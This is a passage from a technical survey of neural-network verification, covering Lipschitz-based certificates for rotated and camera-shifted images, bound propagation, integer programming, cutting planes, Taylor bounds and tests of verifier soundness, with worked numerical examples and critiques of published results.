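rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, with slope 2 each way. Stacking 30 such layers gives a network with one input, 60 hidden neurons and a Lipschitz constant of 2³⁰, more than a billion. Froese and colleagues prove that even with a single input, deciding whether a deep ReLU network ever has a positive output is NP-hard.

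## Using continuity to bound the image change instead of the network

Because a useful Lipschitz constant is hard to prove for a large network, another group of methods applies Lipschitz optimisation only to the image. When a photograph rotates, the rate at which each pixel changes depends on the photograph and the rotation but not on the network, and calculus gives a valid constant for each pixel. The optimisation uses these constants to prove bounds on every pixel, and a standard verifier then uses those bounds to bound the network's output.

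DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes a set of images that contains every rotated version of the original, along with some images that no rotation produces. A second tool, DeepPoly, then certifies the network on the whole set. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes both steps. GeoRobust, by Wang and colleagues, and H²V, by Zhang and colleagues, instead search the network's output directly.

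### Why the constant is easier to prove

To compute the value of one pixel in a rotated image, a program finds the source point, the place in the original image that ends up at that pixel, and takes a weighted average of the four original pixels around it. For each direction, horizontal and vertical, multiply the brightness difference between neighbouring pixels by the speed of the source point in that direction. By the chain rule, the pixel value changes no faster than the sum of these two products.

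In a rotation, a source point 10 pixels from the centre moves 10 pixels per radian. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 10 + 10 = 20 per radian, or 0.35 per degree. The slope jumps whenever the source point crosses into a new group of four pixels. The program therefore computes the largest slope in each group the point can reach and keeps the maximum.

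### Sample, fit and shift

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, by Batten, Zheng and colleagues, refines DeepG's procedure. For the lower bound on one pixel, the basic steps are:

1. Pick random values of the parameter, such as the rotation angle, and compute the pixel's value at each.
2. Fit a straight line that lies on or below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. A linear program does this.
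3. Between the samples, the pixel's value may drop below the line. Find the largest such violation by branch and bound, using a proved Lipschitz constant.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the image slides along the row by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1.5. The first pixel's value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at t = 1, then rises to 0.3 at t = 1.5. Samples at t = 0, 0.5 and 1.5 give values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and the best lower-bounding line for these samples is 0.6 − 0.2t. At t = 1 the line is at 0.4 but the pixel is at 0.1, so the line is too high by 0.3.

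The search has not yet established this. The violation is the line minus the pixel's value. The line has slope 0.2 and the pixel's value has slope at most 0.8, so the violation has Lipschitz constant 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The search evaluates the violation at the middle of each interval, as in the earlier box method, but with the signs reversed because it looks for a maximum.

| Evaluations so far | Largest violation found | Proved upper limit on the violation |
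|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.281 | 0.375 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the search can stop here. Lowering the line by 0.375 gives 0.225 − 0.2t, which is below the pixel's value everywhere.

Lowering the bound by 0.281, the largest violation found, would leave it about 0.02 too high at t = 1. The algorithm that Batten and colleagues print returns only the largest violation found, so a sound shift has to add the tolerance to it. Durand and colleagues, who extend the method to camera motion, add the tolerance. They also evaluate the violation at the ends of each interval, as in the sawtooth method, instead of at the middle, which takes five evaluations instead of seven in the example.

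The upper bound works the same way, with a line above the samples that the search then raises.

### Several lines instead of one

A single line fits a bent curve poorly. For example, if a fourth sample falls at t = 1, the best line becomes 0.9 − 0.8t, which is exact up to t = 1 but 0.6 too low at t = 1.5.

Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines, two in their experiments, and take the highest as the lower bound. They split the parameter range at the sample where the pixel's value is farthest below the upper line, which is t = 1 in the example, and fit one line to the samples on each side. Each line must stay below the samples on both sides. This gives 0.9 − 0.8t and 0.4t − 0.3, and the higher of the two matches the pixel's value exactly.

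This works because the curve has a dip. The highest of several lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so a lower bound of this kind cannot follow a peak. Adding lines can shrink the region between the lower and upper bounds no further than the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. Batten and colleagues found the largest benefit for curves with one sharp corner. For rotations, the advantage over single lines increased with the angle up to about 15 degrees, while for scaling it peaked at a magnification of 1.25.

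Batten and colleagues argue that their bounds need only one verifier run for the whole parameter range, whereas cutting the range into short intervals and certifying each with single lines requires a separate run for every interval.

### What the extra lines achieved

Batten and colleagues tested 50 random images of handwritten digits from MNIST on three small networks. They used the verifier VENUS, which uses integer programming, and limited it to 30 minutes per image. The table gives the results for a network with two convolutional layers.

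| Change to the image | Verified, single lines | Verified, two lines | Average time, single lines | Average time, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The abstract's claim of "up to 32% more verification cases" matches the shear and translation rows. The gain is 32 percentage points over DeepG's type of bound run through the same verifier. On a two-layer network with smaller image changes, the gain was at most six points. On a six-layer network, neither type of bound verified more than 2% of images.

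The paper also reports how many images VENUS "falsified", but these may not all be failures of the network. For shears on the two-layer network, VENUS falsified 80% of images with single lines and verified 26% with two. The percentages add up to 106%, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images got both verdicts. For those images, either the counterexamples are combinations of pixel values that no shear can produce, or one of the verdicts is wrong.

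A second comparison used DeepG's published results. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8%, while Batten and colleagues certified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with two. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with rotation and shear combined, the corresponding figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%. Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the stronger verifier, which can also use the fixed limits on pixel values.

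### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA introduced Super-DeepG. It instead keeps DeepG's single lines and computes them fast enough to make splitting the range into many intervals practical.

Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a direct calculation. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise we could raise it, so Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn as the touching point. The lines through that sample that stay below the other samples have slopes in a known range, and the best slope is at one end of it. In the example with three samples, the lines through the sample at t = 0.5 can have slopes from −0.8 to −0.2. The average sample position is 0.67, to the right of 0.5, so the highest slope, −0.2, brings the line closest to the samples. The formula in the paper swaps the two ends of the range.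 Following it would make the bounds looser but not unsound, because the later shift corrects any line.

To find the shift, Super-DeepG divides the interval into equal parts and goes through them in a single pass. A graphics processor can do this for all the pixels at once. In one test on rotated digits, the largest constant was 29 per radian, and 247 parts were enough to bring the error below about 0.001 on a one-degree interval.

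For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, in one-degree intervals, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98 of 100 images, every one the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65%, with DeepG taking 2,390 seconds and Super-DeepG 7.6. The claimed 526-fold speed-up comes from the digit test, but DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card, so the tests don't show how much of the speed-up comes from the new formulas.

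Super-DeepG's bounds are no tighter than DeepG's, and on the same interval they are looser than Batten and colleagues' piecewise bounds. With six-degree intervals on the rotated digits, Super-DeepG certified 86 images, compared with 91 for the piecewise bounds. With one-degree intervals, it certified 98 and took 0.4 seconds, far less than the 28.3 seconds Batten and colleagues reported. For a single parameter, dividing the range into smaller intervals seems to work better than adding lines to the bounds.

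Cohen and colleagues also compared Super-DeepG with FGV, a very fast tool that uses intervals to bound each operation in the rotation separately. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FGV never certified more than 23% of images, no matter how short the intervals were. On a network trained specifically for this kind of certification, both tools certified about 63% in roughly a second per image. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, an ordinary network classified 59% of images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to five degrees.

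### Moving the camera

Turning a camera changes the perspective in the image, unlike rotating a photograph. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, the views before and after the camera moves are related by a homography, a mapping that takes straight lines to straight lines. Durand and colleagues (2026) derive the homography for each kind of camera movement and use it in place of the image rotation.

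The calculus is still manageable. Suppose the camera has focal length f, measured in pixels, and turns sideways by an angle ψ. For a pixel on the image's horizontal midline, at an angle α from the camera's axis, the source point is at a distance

f · tan(α + ψ)

from the centre. It therefore moves at f/cos²(α + ψ) pixels per radian, which is largest at one end of the range of ψ. With f = 100, a pixel 20 places from the centre and a turn of up to five degrees, the source point moves at most 109 pixels per radian, or 1.9 per degree. The formula fails when α + ψ reaches 90 degrees, but in these tests that would have taken a turn of at least 72 degrees.

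The paper's headline figures are an 89% speed-up and 7% tighter bounds, compared with the code of Batten and colleagues. The comparison uses flat rotations because the older code cannot handle perspective. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by five degrees, the time to compute the bounds fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds, but the bounds were only 1% tighter. For 20-degree rotations, the bounds were 7% tighter, but the time fell by only 40%.

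Durand and colleagues then certified networks from the verification competition against camera movements, using 100 images from each dataset. GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
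| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They may be right to describe these results as "systematic weaknesses" of the networks, but a low percentage can also come from loose bounds. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for a one-degree yaw to zero for ten degrees, which we would expect under either explanation. The black borders that appear when the image moves also lower the share. On CIFAR-10, filling them with copies of the edge pixels raised it from 34% to 42% for yaws of up to 2.5 degrees.

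The last test used a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. Durand and colleagues trained this small network on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and did not train it for robustness. The method certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of one degree.

The first figure is surprisingly low. If the camera is 100 metres above the ground, moving it 10 cm sideways shifts a point near the bottom of such an image by about 0.016 pixels, so no pixel value can change by more than 0.016. The search tolerance in the competition tests was 0.01, and a verifier has to let every pixel vary independently by about that much. With a similar tolerance here, a network that has not been toughened could well fail on the enlarged set of images even if it classifies every real image correctly.

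An erratum from April 2026 also says that the piecewise linear code left the slope of the fitted line, 0.2 in the example, out of its Lipschitz constant, which can make the constant too small. If a pixel's value rises at 0.8 while the line falls at 0.2, the violation changes at a rate of 1, not 0.8. The erratum doesn't say whether any results changed. Cohen and colleagues took their code for the constants from Batten and colleagues, so it is worth checking that Super-DeepG includes the slope term.

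### What the method gains and gives up

An error like that is easy to fix because anyone can check the constant against a formula. The proof does not rely on slopes sampled from the network, so it cannot miss a narrow dip in the margin. If the pixel bounds are valid and the verifier is sound, the certificate covers every angle in the range.

The method loses the most precision by bounding each pixel separately, although all pixels depend on the same few parameters. Suppose two pixels follow the curve in the example, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but if the verifier uses only the range 0.1 to 0.9 for each pixel, it must allow a difference of 0.8. Linear bounds keep part of the connection, because both pixels' bounds depend on the same t. Ignoring the search tolerance, single lines reduce the possible difference to 0.6, and two lower lines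 reduce it to 0.4. Splitting the range at t = 1 reduces it to zero, because the curve is straight on each side. A direct search over the margin avoids this problem because it evaluates only real transformed images.

The computation also grows with the size of the image, since every pixel needs its own bounds. For the competition networks, computing the bounds took 42 seconds per image on MNIST and 31 minutes on CIFAR-10. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as with any grid. If each of four parameters were split into 247 parts, Super-DeepG would need 3.7 billion cells for each pixel, although a coarser grid would still give valid bounds.

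For camera motion, the certificate also depends on the scene. A homography doesn't account for objects that stick out of the plane or hide one another as the camera moves, so a certificate for a runway doesn't cover a truck parked on it. But the formula for pure camera rotations holds for any scene, because rotating the camera doesn't change which objects are hidden.

Finally, the verifier must be able to handle the network. The largest network in Super-DeepG's tests has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. GeoRobust has run on far larger networks, but without a proof.

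## How the certificates compare with those of other verifiers

DeepG and its successors use a Lipschitz constant to bound the pixel values, but rely on a verifier such as DeepPoly or VENUS to analyze the network. These verifiers work through the weights layer by layer and need no continuity constant. They are the main alternatives to the search methods, and on some networks they find the exact minimum in a single pass.

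### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation sends the input box through the network and computes a range for each neuron in turn. Take the running example

w(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

on the interval from 0 to 1. The first neuron receives 0.6 − x, which lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so its output lies between 0 and 0.6. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4. The range of w is therefore

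0.2 + 2·[0, 0.6] + [0, 0.4] = [0.2, 1.8].

The lower end of the interval is exactly the true minimum, 0.2, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients and both are zero at x = 0.6. The sawtooth search with K = 2 gets close to 0.2 but never reaches it. The upper end of the interval is less accurate, as it exceeds the true maximum of 1.4.

Changing the signs and biases gives a network on which intervals are loose:

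q(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

This function equals 0.2 up to x = 0.3, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.6 and stays there. The two neurons have ranges [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.4], so the interval lower bound is 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2. For q to be that low, x would have to be at most 0.3 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

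The continuity method does better on q. The interval Jacobian gives a proven Lipschitz constant of 1, and the sawtooth search then needs three evaluations. The values at the ends, 0.2 and 0.5, give a lower bound of −0.15, and the third evaluation, at the input 0.35, raises it to 0.05. Intervals can also succeed if we split the input box. The two halves have lower bounds of 0.2 and 0, and halving the right one again gives 0.25 on both pieces, so the proof takes five interval passes.

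Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines. In q the second neuron is subtracted, so we need a line above it, and 0.4x is the lowest one that works. The first neuron needs a line below it, and s(x − 0.3) works for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give

q(x) ≥ 0.2 + s(x − 0.3) − 0.4x.

The original CROWN rule would set s = 1, because the neuron's input range extends farther above zero than below it. The bound is then −0.1. With s = 0.4, x cancels and the bound is 0.08, which proves that q is positive. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early only makes the bound looser, whereas an estimated Lipschitz constant that is too small makes the bound wrong.

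In deeper networks, the bounds can become very loose as the input box grows. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ten images of handwritten digits, using integer programming to find the true minimum. The α-CROWN bound was on average 0.47 too low when each pixel could change by 0.01, and 35.5 too low when each pixel could change by 0.1.

Treating part of the network exactly can reduce the loss. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) does this for the first convolutional layer of video networks and propagates bounds through the rest. It considers attackers who can alter only some frames, or only patches within consecutive frames, and reports a certified accuracy 1.7 times that of existing verification methods. H²V's video results concern geometric changes instead, and they are proofs only if its soundness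 conditions hold.

### Integer programming and branching on neurons

Integer programming gives the exact minimum of a ReLU network by treating each undecided neuron as a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a neuron's input t lies between −a and b, and y is its output. Let z be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ b·z, y ≤ t + a·(1 − z)

force y to equal ReLU(t). If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve but gives only a lower bound. For q, this bound is 0.08, the same as the best linear bound above. Requiring whole values of z gives the exact minimum, 0.2.

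Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found that the solver's time rose almost exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, from milliseconds to beyond their limit of 2,500 seconds. A larger network or a wider input box leaves more neurons undecided.

Branch and bound over neurons explores the same cases with bounds that take less computation to find. It splits an undecided neuron into on and off cases, bounds each separately, and discards a case once its lower bound is positive. For q, one split is enough. If the second neuron is off, q is at least 0.2. If it is on, x is at least 0.6, so the first neuron is on too and q is exactly 0.5.

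In a deep network, the condition that a neuron is on can describe a complicated set of inputs, so the verifier cannot simply shorten the input interval. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and we want a lower bound on x when x − 0.6 ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, x is then at least x − β(x − 0.6), which equals 0.6 when β = 1. Without the condition, the lower bound would be 0. Graphics processors are well suited to these calculations because they can bound many cases at once.

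The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2024 verification competition, combines these methods. Given enough time, it is complete for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed.

### Cutting planes

Ordinary branching uses a proved case only to discard that case. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, also use it to tighten the bounds elsewhere. If the verifier proves that the output is safe whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on, so

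z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

This inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it removes part of the search space. The original cut doesn't help in the rest of the same search tree. If the tree first splits on neuron 1, every case on the other side has z₁ = 1, so it already satisfies the cut. The BICCOS method therefore tries to shorten the list of neurons. If neuron 3 being off is enough to prove safety, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also constrains the cases where neuron 1 is on. BICCOS also grows several small search trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

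Zhou, Brix and colleagues ran BICCOS and two earlier versions of α,β-CROWN on competition problems. The last column of the table gives their upper bound on what any method could verify.

| Set of problems | β-CROWN | With cuts from an integer-programming solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval, 2022 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 94 |
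| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The solver's cuts helped on the smaller Oval networks but not on the larger ones, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS verified a few more problems on those larger networks. On the 2024 CIFAR-100 set, 43 problems below the upper limit remained unverified.

These cuts can prove that the minimum is positive without giving a lower bound on it. For example, if the verifier has proved that q is positive when the second neuron is off, the cut z₂ ≥ 1 removes that case. The minimum over what remains is 0.5, although the true minimum is 0.2. To get a certified lower bound on the margin, a user must therefore keep the bound from every discarded case and take the smallest.

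### Bounds that use derivatives

Some continuity-based methods get tighter bounds from the derivatives of a smooth network. ReachLipBnB, the box search by Entesari and colleagues, uses the margin h(c) at the centre of a region and a Lipschitz constant L. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* adds the gradient at the centre. On a ball of radius r,

h(x) ≥ h(c) − ‖∇h(c)‖·r − ½M·r²,

where M limits how fast the gradient can change. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one step further with a method called HITAB:

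h(x) ≥ h(c) − ‖∇h(c)‖·r − ½λ·r² − (1/6)T·r³.

Here λ is the strongest downward curvature at the centre, or zero if there is none, and T bounds how fast the second derivatives can change.

Suppose the margin at the centre is 1 and the gradient there has length 1, with L = 4, M = 6, λ = 1 and T = 12. The Lipschitz bound is 1 − 4r, which certifies radii below 0.25. The gradient bound, 1 − r − 3r², certifies radii below about 0.43, and the HITAB bound, 1 − r − 0.5r² − 2r³, certifies radii below about 0.54.

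On large regions, the simpler bounds can be tighter. The gradient bound is at least as good as the Lipschitz bound when r is at most 2(L − ‖∇h(c)‖)/M, which equals 1 in this example. The bound with curvature is at least as good as the gradient bound when r is at most 3(M − λ)/T, which equals 1.25. HITAB computes all three bounds and keeps the best, which takes almost no extra work because the most detailed bound already requires the other constants.

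Entesari and Fazlyab compute a proven value of T from the weights, layer by layer. Their calculation covers fully connected networks whose activation function and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz continuous. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU.

They describe the remaining error as cubic in the radius. That is true of their bound at each point, but the formula above can lose more because it treats the steepest descent and the strongest downward curvature as if they were in the same direction. If the directions differ, this extra loss is proportional to r². The certificate is still valid, but it improves more slowly on small boxes than the cubic term suggests.

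Both papers test their bounds on a neural-network controller for a quadrotor. The network has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and tanh activations. The task is to bound the positions and speeds the quadrotor can reach over ten time steps. LipLT is a faster but less accurate alternative to LipSDP.

| Paper | Bound | Constants from | Tolerance | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lipschitz | LipSDP | 0.01 | 4.89 million | 679 s |
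| 2024 | Gradient | LipLT | 0.01 | 0.93 million | 386 s |
| 2024 | Gradient | LipSDP | 0.01 | 0.46 million | 181 s |
| 2026 | Gradient | LipLT | 0.01 | 0.91 million | 320 s |
| 2026 | HITAB | LipLT | 0.01 | 0.12 million | 109 s |
| 2026 | Gradient | LipLT | 0.001 | 1.61 million | 555 s |
| 2026 | HITAB | LipLT | 0.001 | 0.43 million | 531 s |

The 2024 paper's main comparison uses LipSDP for the Lipschitz bound and LipLT for the gradient bound, which understates the benefit of the gradient. With LipSDP for both, the gradient bound needs less than a tenth as many boxes as the Lipschitz bound. The gradient method also proved that the quadrotor avoids two obstacles, while ReachLipBnB failed to do so because it reached its memory limit of 20,000 active boxes.

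HITAB's speed advantage depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, it was about three times as fast as the gradient bound. At 0.001, it used about a quarter as many boxes but took almost as long, because each box took 3.6 times as long to process. For every box, HITAB computes all the second derivatives and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix they form. For larger networks, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating that eigenvalue with power iteration, but the certificate would then have to include a bound on the estimate's error.

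### Closing the gap from both sides

β-CROWN's lower bound does not show how close it is to the minimum, so Li and colleagues combine it with a stronger way of finding upper bounds. Their tool, E-Globe, writes each undecided neuron's input as t = p − n, where p and n are non-negative and p·n = 0. At least one of them must then be zero, so p is exactly ReLU(t). A nonlinear solver looks for a low margin under these conditions. It may find only a local minimum, but any exact solution is a real evaluation of the network and therefore an upper bound.

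In practice the solver allows p·n to be as large as 0.00001, so at t = 0, p can be about 0.003 instead of zero. Li and colleagues report that this has a negligible effect on the final bound. Running the network on the input that the solver finds removes doubt about this effect, apart from rounding error.

On the ten digit images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the solver's upper bound averaged 0.43 above the true minimum. The solver took 1.4 seconds per image, while integer programming took 161 seconds. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, its average error was 0.003, compared with 0.204 for projected gradient descent.

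Every input that projected gradient descent tries gives a valid upper bound, even if the margin there is positive. But Li and colleagues count the method as failing whenever it finds no counterexample, which is why they also say it produced upper bounds for only 42% of those images. The difference in average error is better evidence for E-Globe than that percentage.

The full method alternates between the two bounds. The solver starts from its previous solution, which made it two to five times as fast in one test, and the on/off pattern it finds helps to choose the next neuron to split. Li and colleagues report that the method is two to three orders of magnitude faster than integer programming, depending on the accepted gap. However, they tested the full method on only one problem, which takes more than 2,000 seconds to solve with integer programming.

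Their printed algorithm also combines the lower bounds incorrectly. After splitting a case in two, it takes the largest of the old bound and the two new ones. A bound for one half may not hold on the other, so the overall bound must be the smallest over all the open cases. For example, splitting the earlier network v(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.6) at 0.6 produces halves with minima of 0.2 and −0.2, and the printed rule would give a lower bound of 0.2 for the whole interval. This may well be a misprint that is absent from the code, but anyone reimplementing the method would need to correct it.

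### The methods side by side

In the table, "yes" in the second column assumes exact arithmetic and correct code.

| Method | Is the lower bound proved? | Cost grows mainly with | Networks | Needs the weights? | Result at a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity search, proved constant | Yes | Inputs and the constant | Any with a provable constant | Yes, to prove the constant | Lower bound and gap |
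| Continuity search, estimated constant | No | Inputs and the estimate | Any Lipschitz network | No | Lowest value found and an unproved lower value |
| Bound propagation, one pass | Yes | Network size | Most standard layers | Yes | Normally finishes, but the bound may be loose |
| Integer programming | Yes | Undecided neurons | Piecewise linear | Yes | Lower bound, and a gap if the solver has found a solution |
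| Branching on neurons | Yes | Undecided neurons | ReLU, with extensions to other activations | Yes | Usually "unknown" |
| Taylor bounds with box splitting | Yes | Inputs and curvature | Smooth, fully connected | Yes | Lower bound and gap |
| E-Globe | Yes, with the corrected rule | Undecided neurons | ReLU | Yes | Lower bound and gap |

The choice of verifier depends largely on whether the problem has few inputs or few undecided neurons. A continuity search is practical when the only inputs are a rotation and a shift, even if the network has millions of neurons, provided the Lipschitz or Hölder constant is small enough. When thousands of pixels can each change slightly, searching over a grid is infeasible, but bound propagation may leave only a few neurons undecided.

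The number of inputs can still matter when a verifier branches on neurons. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used the margin's gradient to measure how many input coordinates have a real effect on the margin. When that number was small, the share of undecided neurons had little effect on how often verifiers ran out of time. In one set of image problems, the seven problems with more than 1,000 effective coordinates each went unsolved by at least three of the five verifiers tested.

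They also measured how loose interval bounds are by dividing the gap between the lowest sampled margin and the interval lower bound by the size of that margin. For q, this ratio is 2 if the samples include the minimum. For the last 16 problems in a set of digit classifiers, the ratio was at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude higher than for the rest of the set.

### Errors in verifiers that are sound on paper

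Testing a verifier's code for wrong verdicts requires problems with known answers, but most problems in the verification competition have no known answer. According to Troxell and colleagues, the organisers use a majority vote to settle disagreements caused by numerical tolerance. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, they treat the network as safe. A false "safe" verdict can therefore go unnoticed if every other tool agrees or runs out of time.

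The 2026 competition found faulty results from eight of thirteen tools. Its count of those results could therefore be too low if the organisers used the same rule that year.

SoundnessBench addresses this with counterexamples that its designers planted during training, so a "safe" verdict on those problems must be wrong. It exposed the average-pooling error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Troxell and colleagues do the opposite with VeriStressGT, a set of methods for building networks that are safe by construction. For these networks, any reported counterexample must be wrong. The constructions include:

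- **Paired biases.** The network subtracts one ReLU from another that has the same input but a larger bias, as in q. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately may not be able to prove this.
- **Contractive layers.** Every layer shrinks distances by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1/2, ten layers shrink them by 1,024, and the correct class has a large enough lead to absorb any change that remains. The proof is a Lipschitz certificate.
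- **Corners.** The margin is a concave function, so its minimum over a box is at a corner. Evaluating the corners proves the answer.
- **Exact radius.** Integer programming finds the distance to the nearest counterexample, and the test uses a slightly smaller box.

Five verifiers ran on 225 safe problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. The table shows how many each verifier solved. Some zeros occur because the verifier does not support that type of network.

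| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Attention layers | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron pairs that are never both off | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
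| Output constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

Every verifier solved all the contractive problems, so the networks that were easy for a Lipschitz bound were also easy for the other verifiers. α,β-CROWN solved the most problems overall but fewer exact-radius problems than NeuralSAT or nnenum. The tests ran on CPUs, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it can use GPUs to bound many cases at once.

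Several verifiers reported counterexamples in networks that have none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance, for example when the box extended to 99.9% of the exact radius. Suppose the nearest counterexample is 0.01 away and the margin falls towards it with slope 10. At 99.9% of that distance, the margin is still positive, but only about 0.0001. A tool that ignores differences smaller than 0.001 could accept that input as a counterexample.

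The exact-radius labels have a similar weakness, because the integer-programming solver that computes the radius also works with rounded numbers. The 0.1% reduction in the box has to be large enough to cover the solver's error. The other constructions mentioned above don't depend on a solver in this way.

Troxell and colleagues also tried boxes slightly larger than the exact radius, which do contain counterexamples. This exposed a bug that made a popular verifier return false "safe" results. The code mishandled conditions joined by "or", which are common in classification because a network is unsafe if any one of several wrong classes can score higher than the right one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

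Continuity-based tools also need tests of this kind, since rounding or a coding error can make a supposedly proved constant K too small. But their certificates may be easier to check. Once K is proved, a second program can re-evaluate the trial points and confirm that their bounds cover the whole input set. To check a search over neurons, the program would need the multipliers for every case.

### Missing comparisons

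The experiments described above don't show whether a continuity search or a current neuron-branching verifier is faster on the same problem. Ruan and colleagues took SHERLOCK's running times from another paper, which measured them on a different machine. Entesari and Fazlyab compare HITAB only with its 2024 predecessor. They mention GenBaB, an obvious rival that extends neuron branching to smooth activations, but don't test against it. Li and colleagues measure E-Globe's full speedup only against integer programming.

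A fair test would run the continuity search and α,β-CROWN on the same machine and network, with the same few inputs, such as the rotation angle, scale and two shifts of a photograph. The continuity search would use a proved constant, and its time would include computing that constant. α,β-CROWN could receive the image transformation as extra layers in front of the network, or it could receive linear pixel bounds like those from DeepG, in which case its time would include computing those bounds.

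The test should also vary the number of inputs and the size of the network separately. Increasing the inputs from two to six would show where the continuity search becomes too slow, and deepening the network would show when too many neurons remain undecided. Recording both lower bounds after one second, ten seconds and ten minutes would be more informative than counting verdicts, because a method that returns "unknown" may have been very close to a proof.
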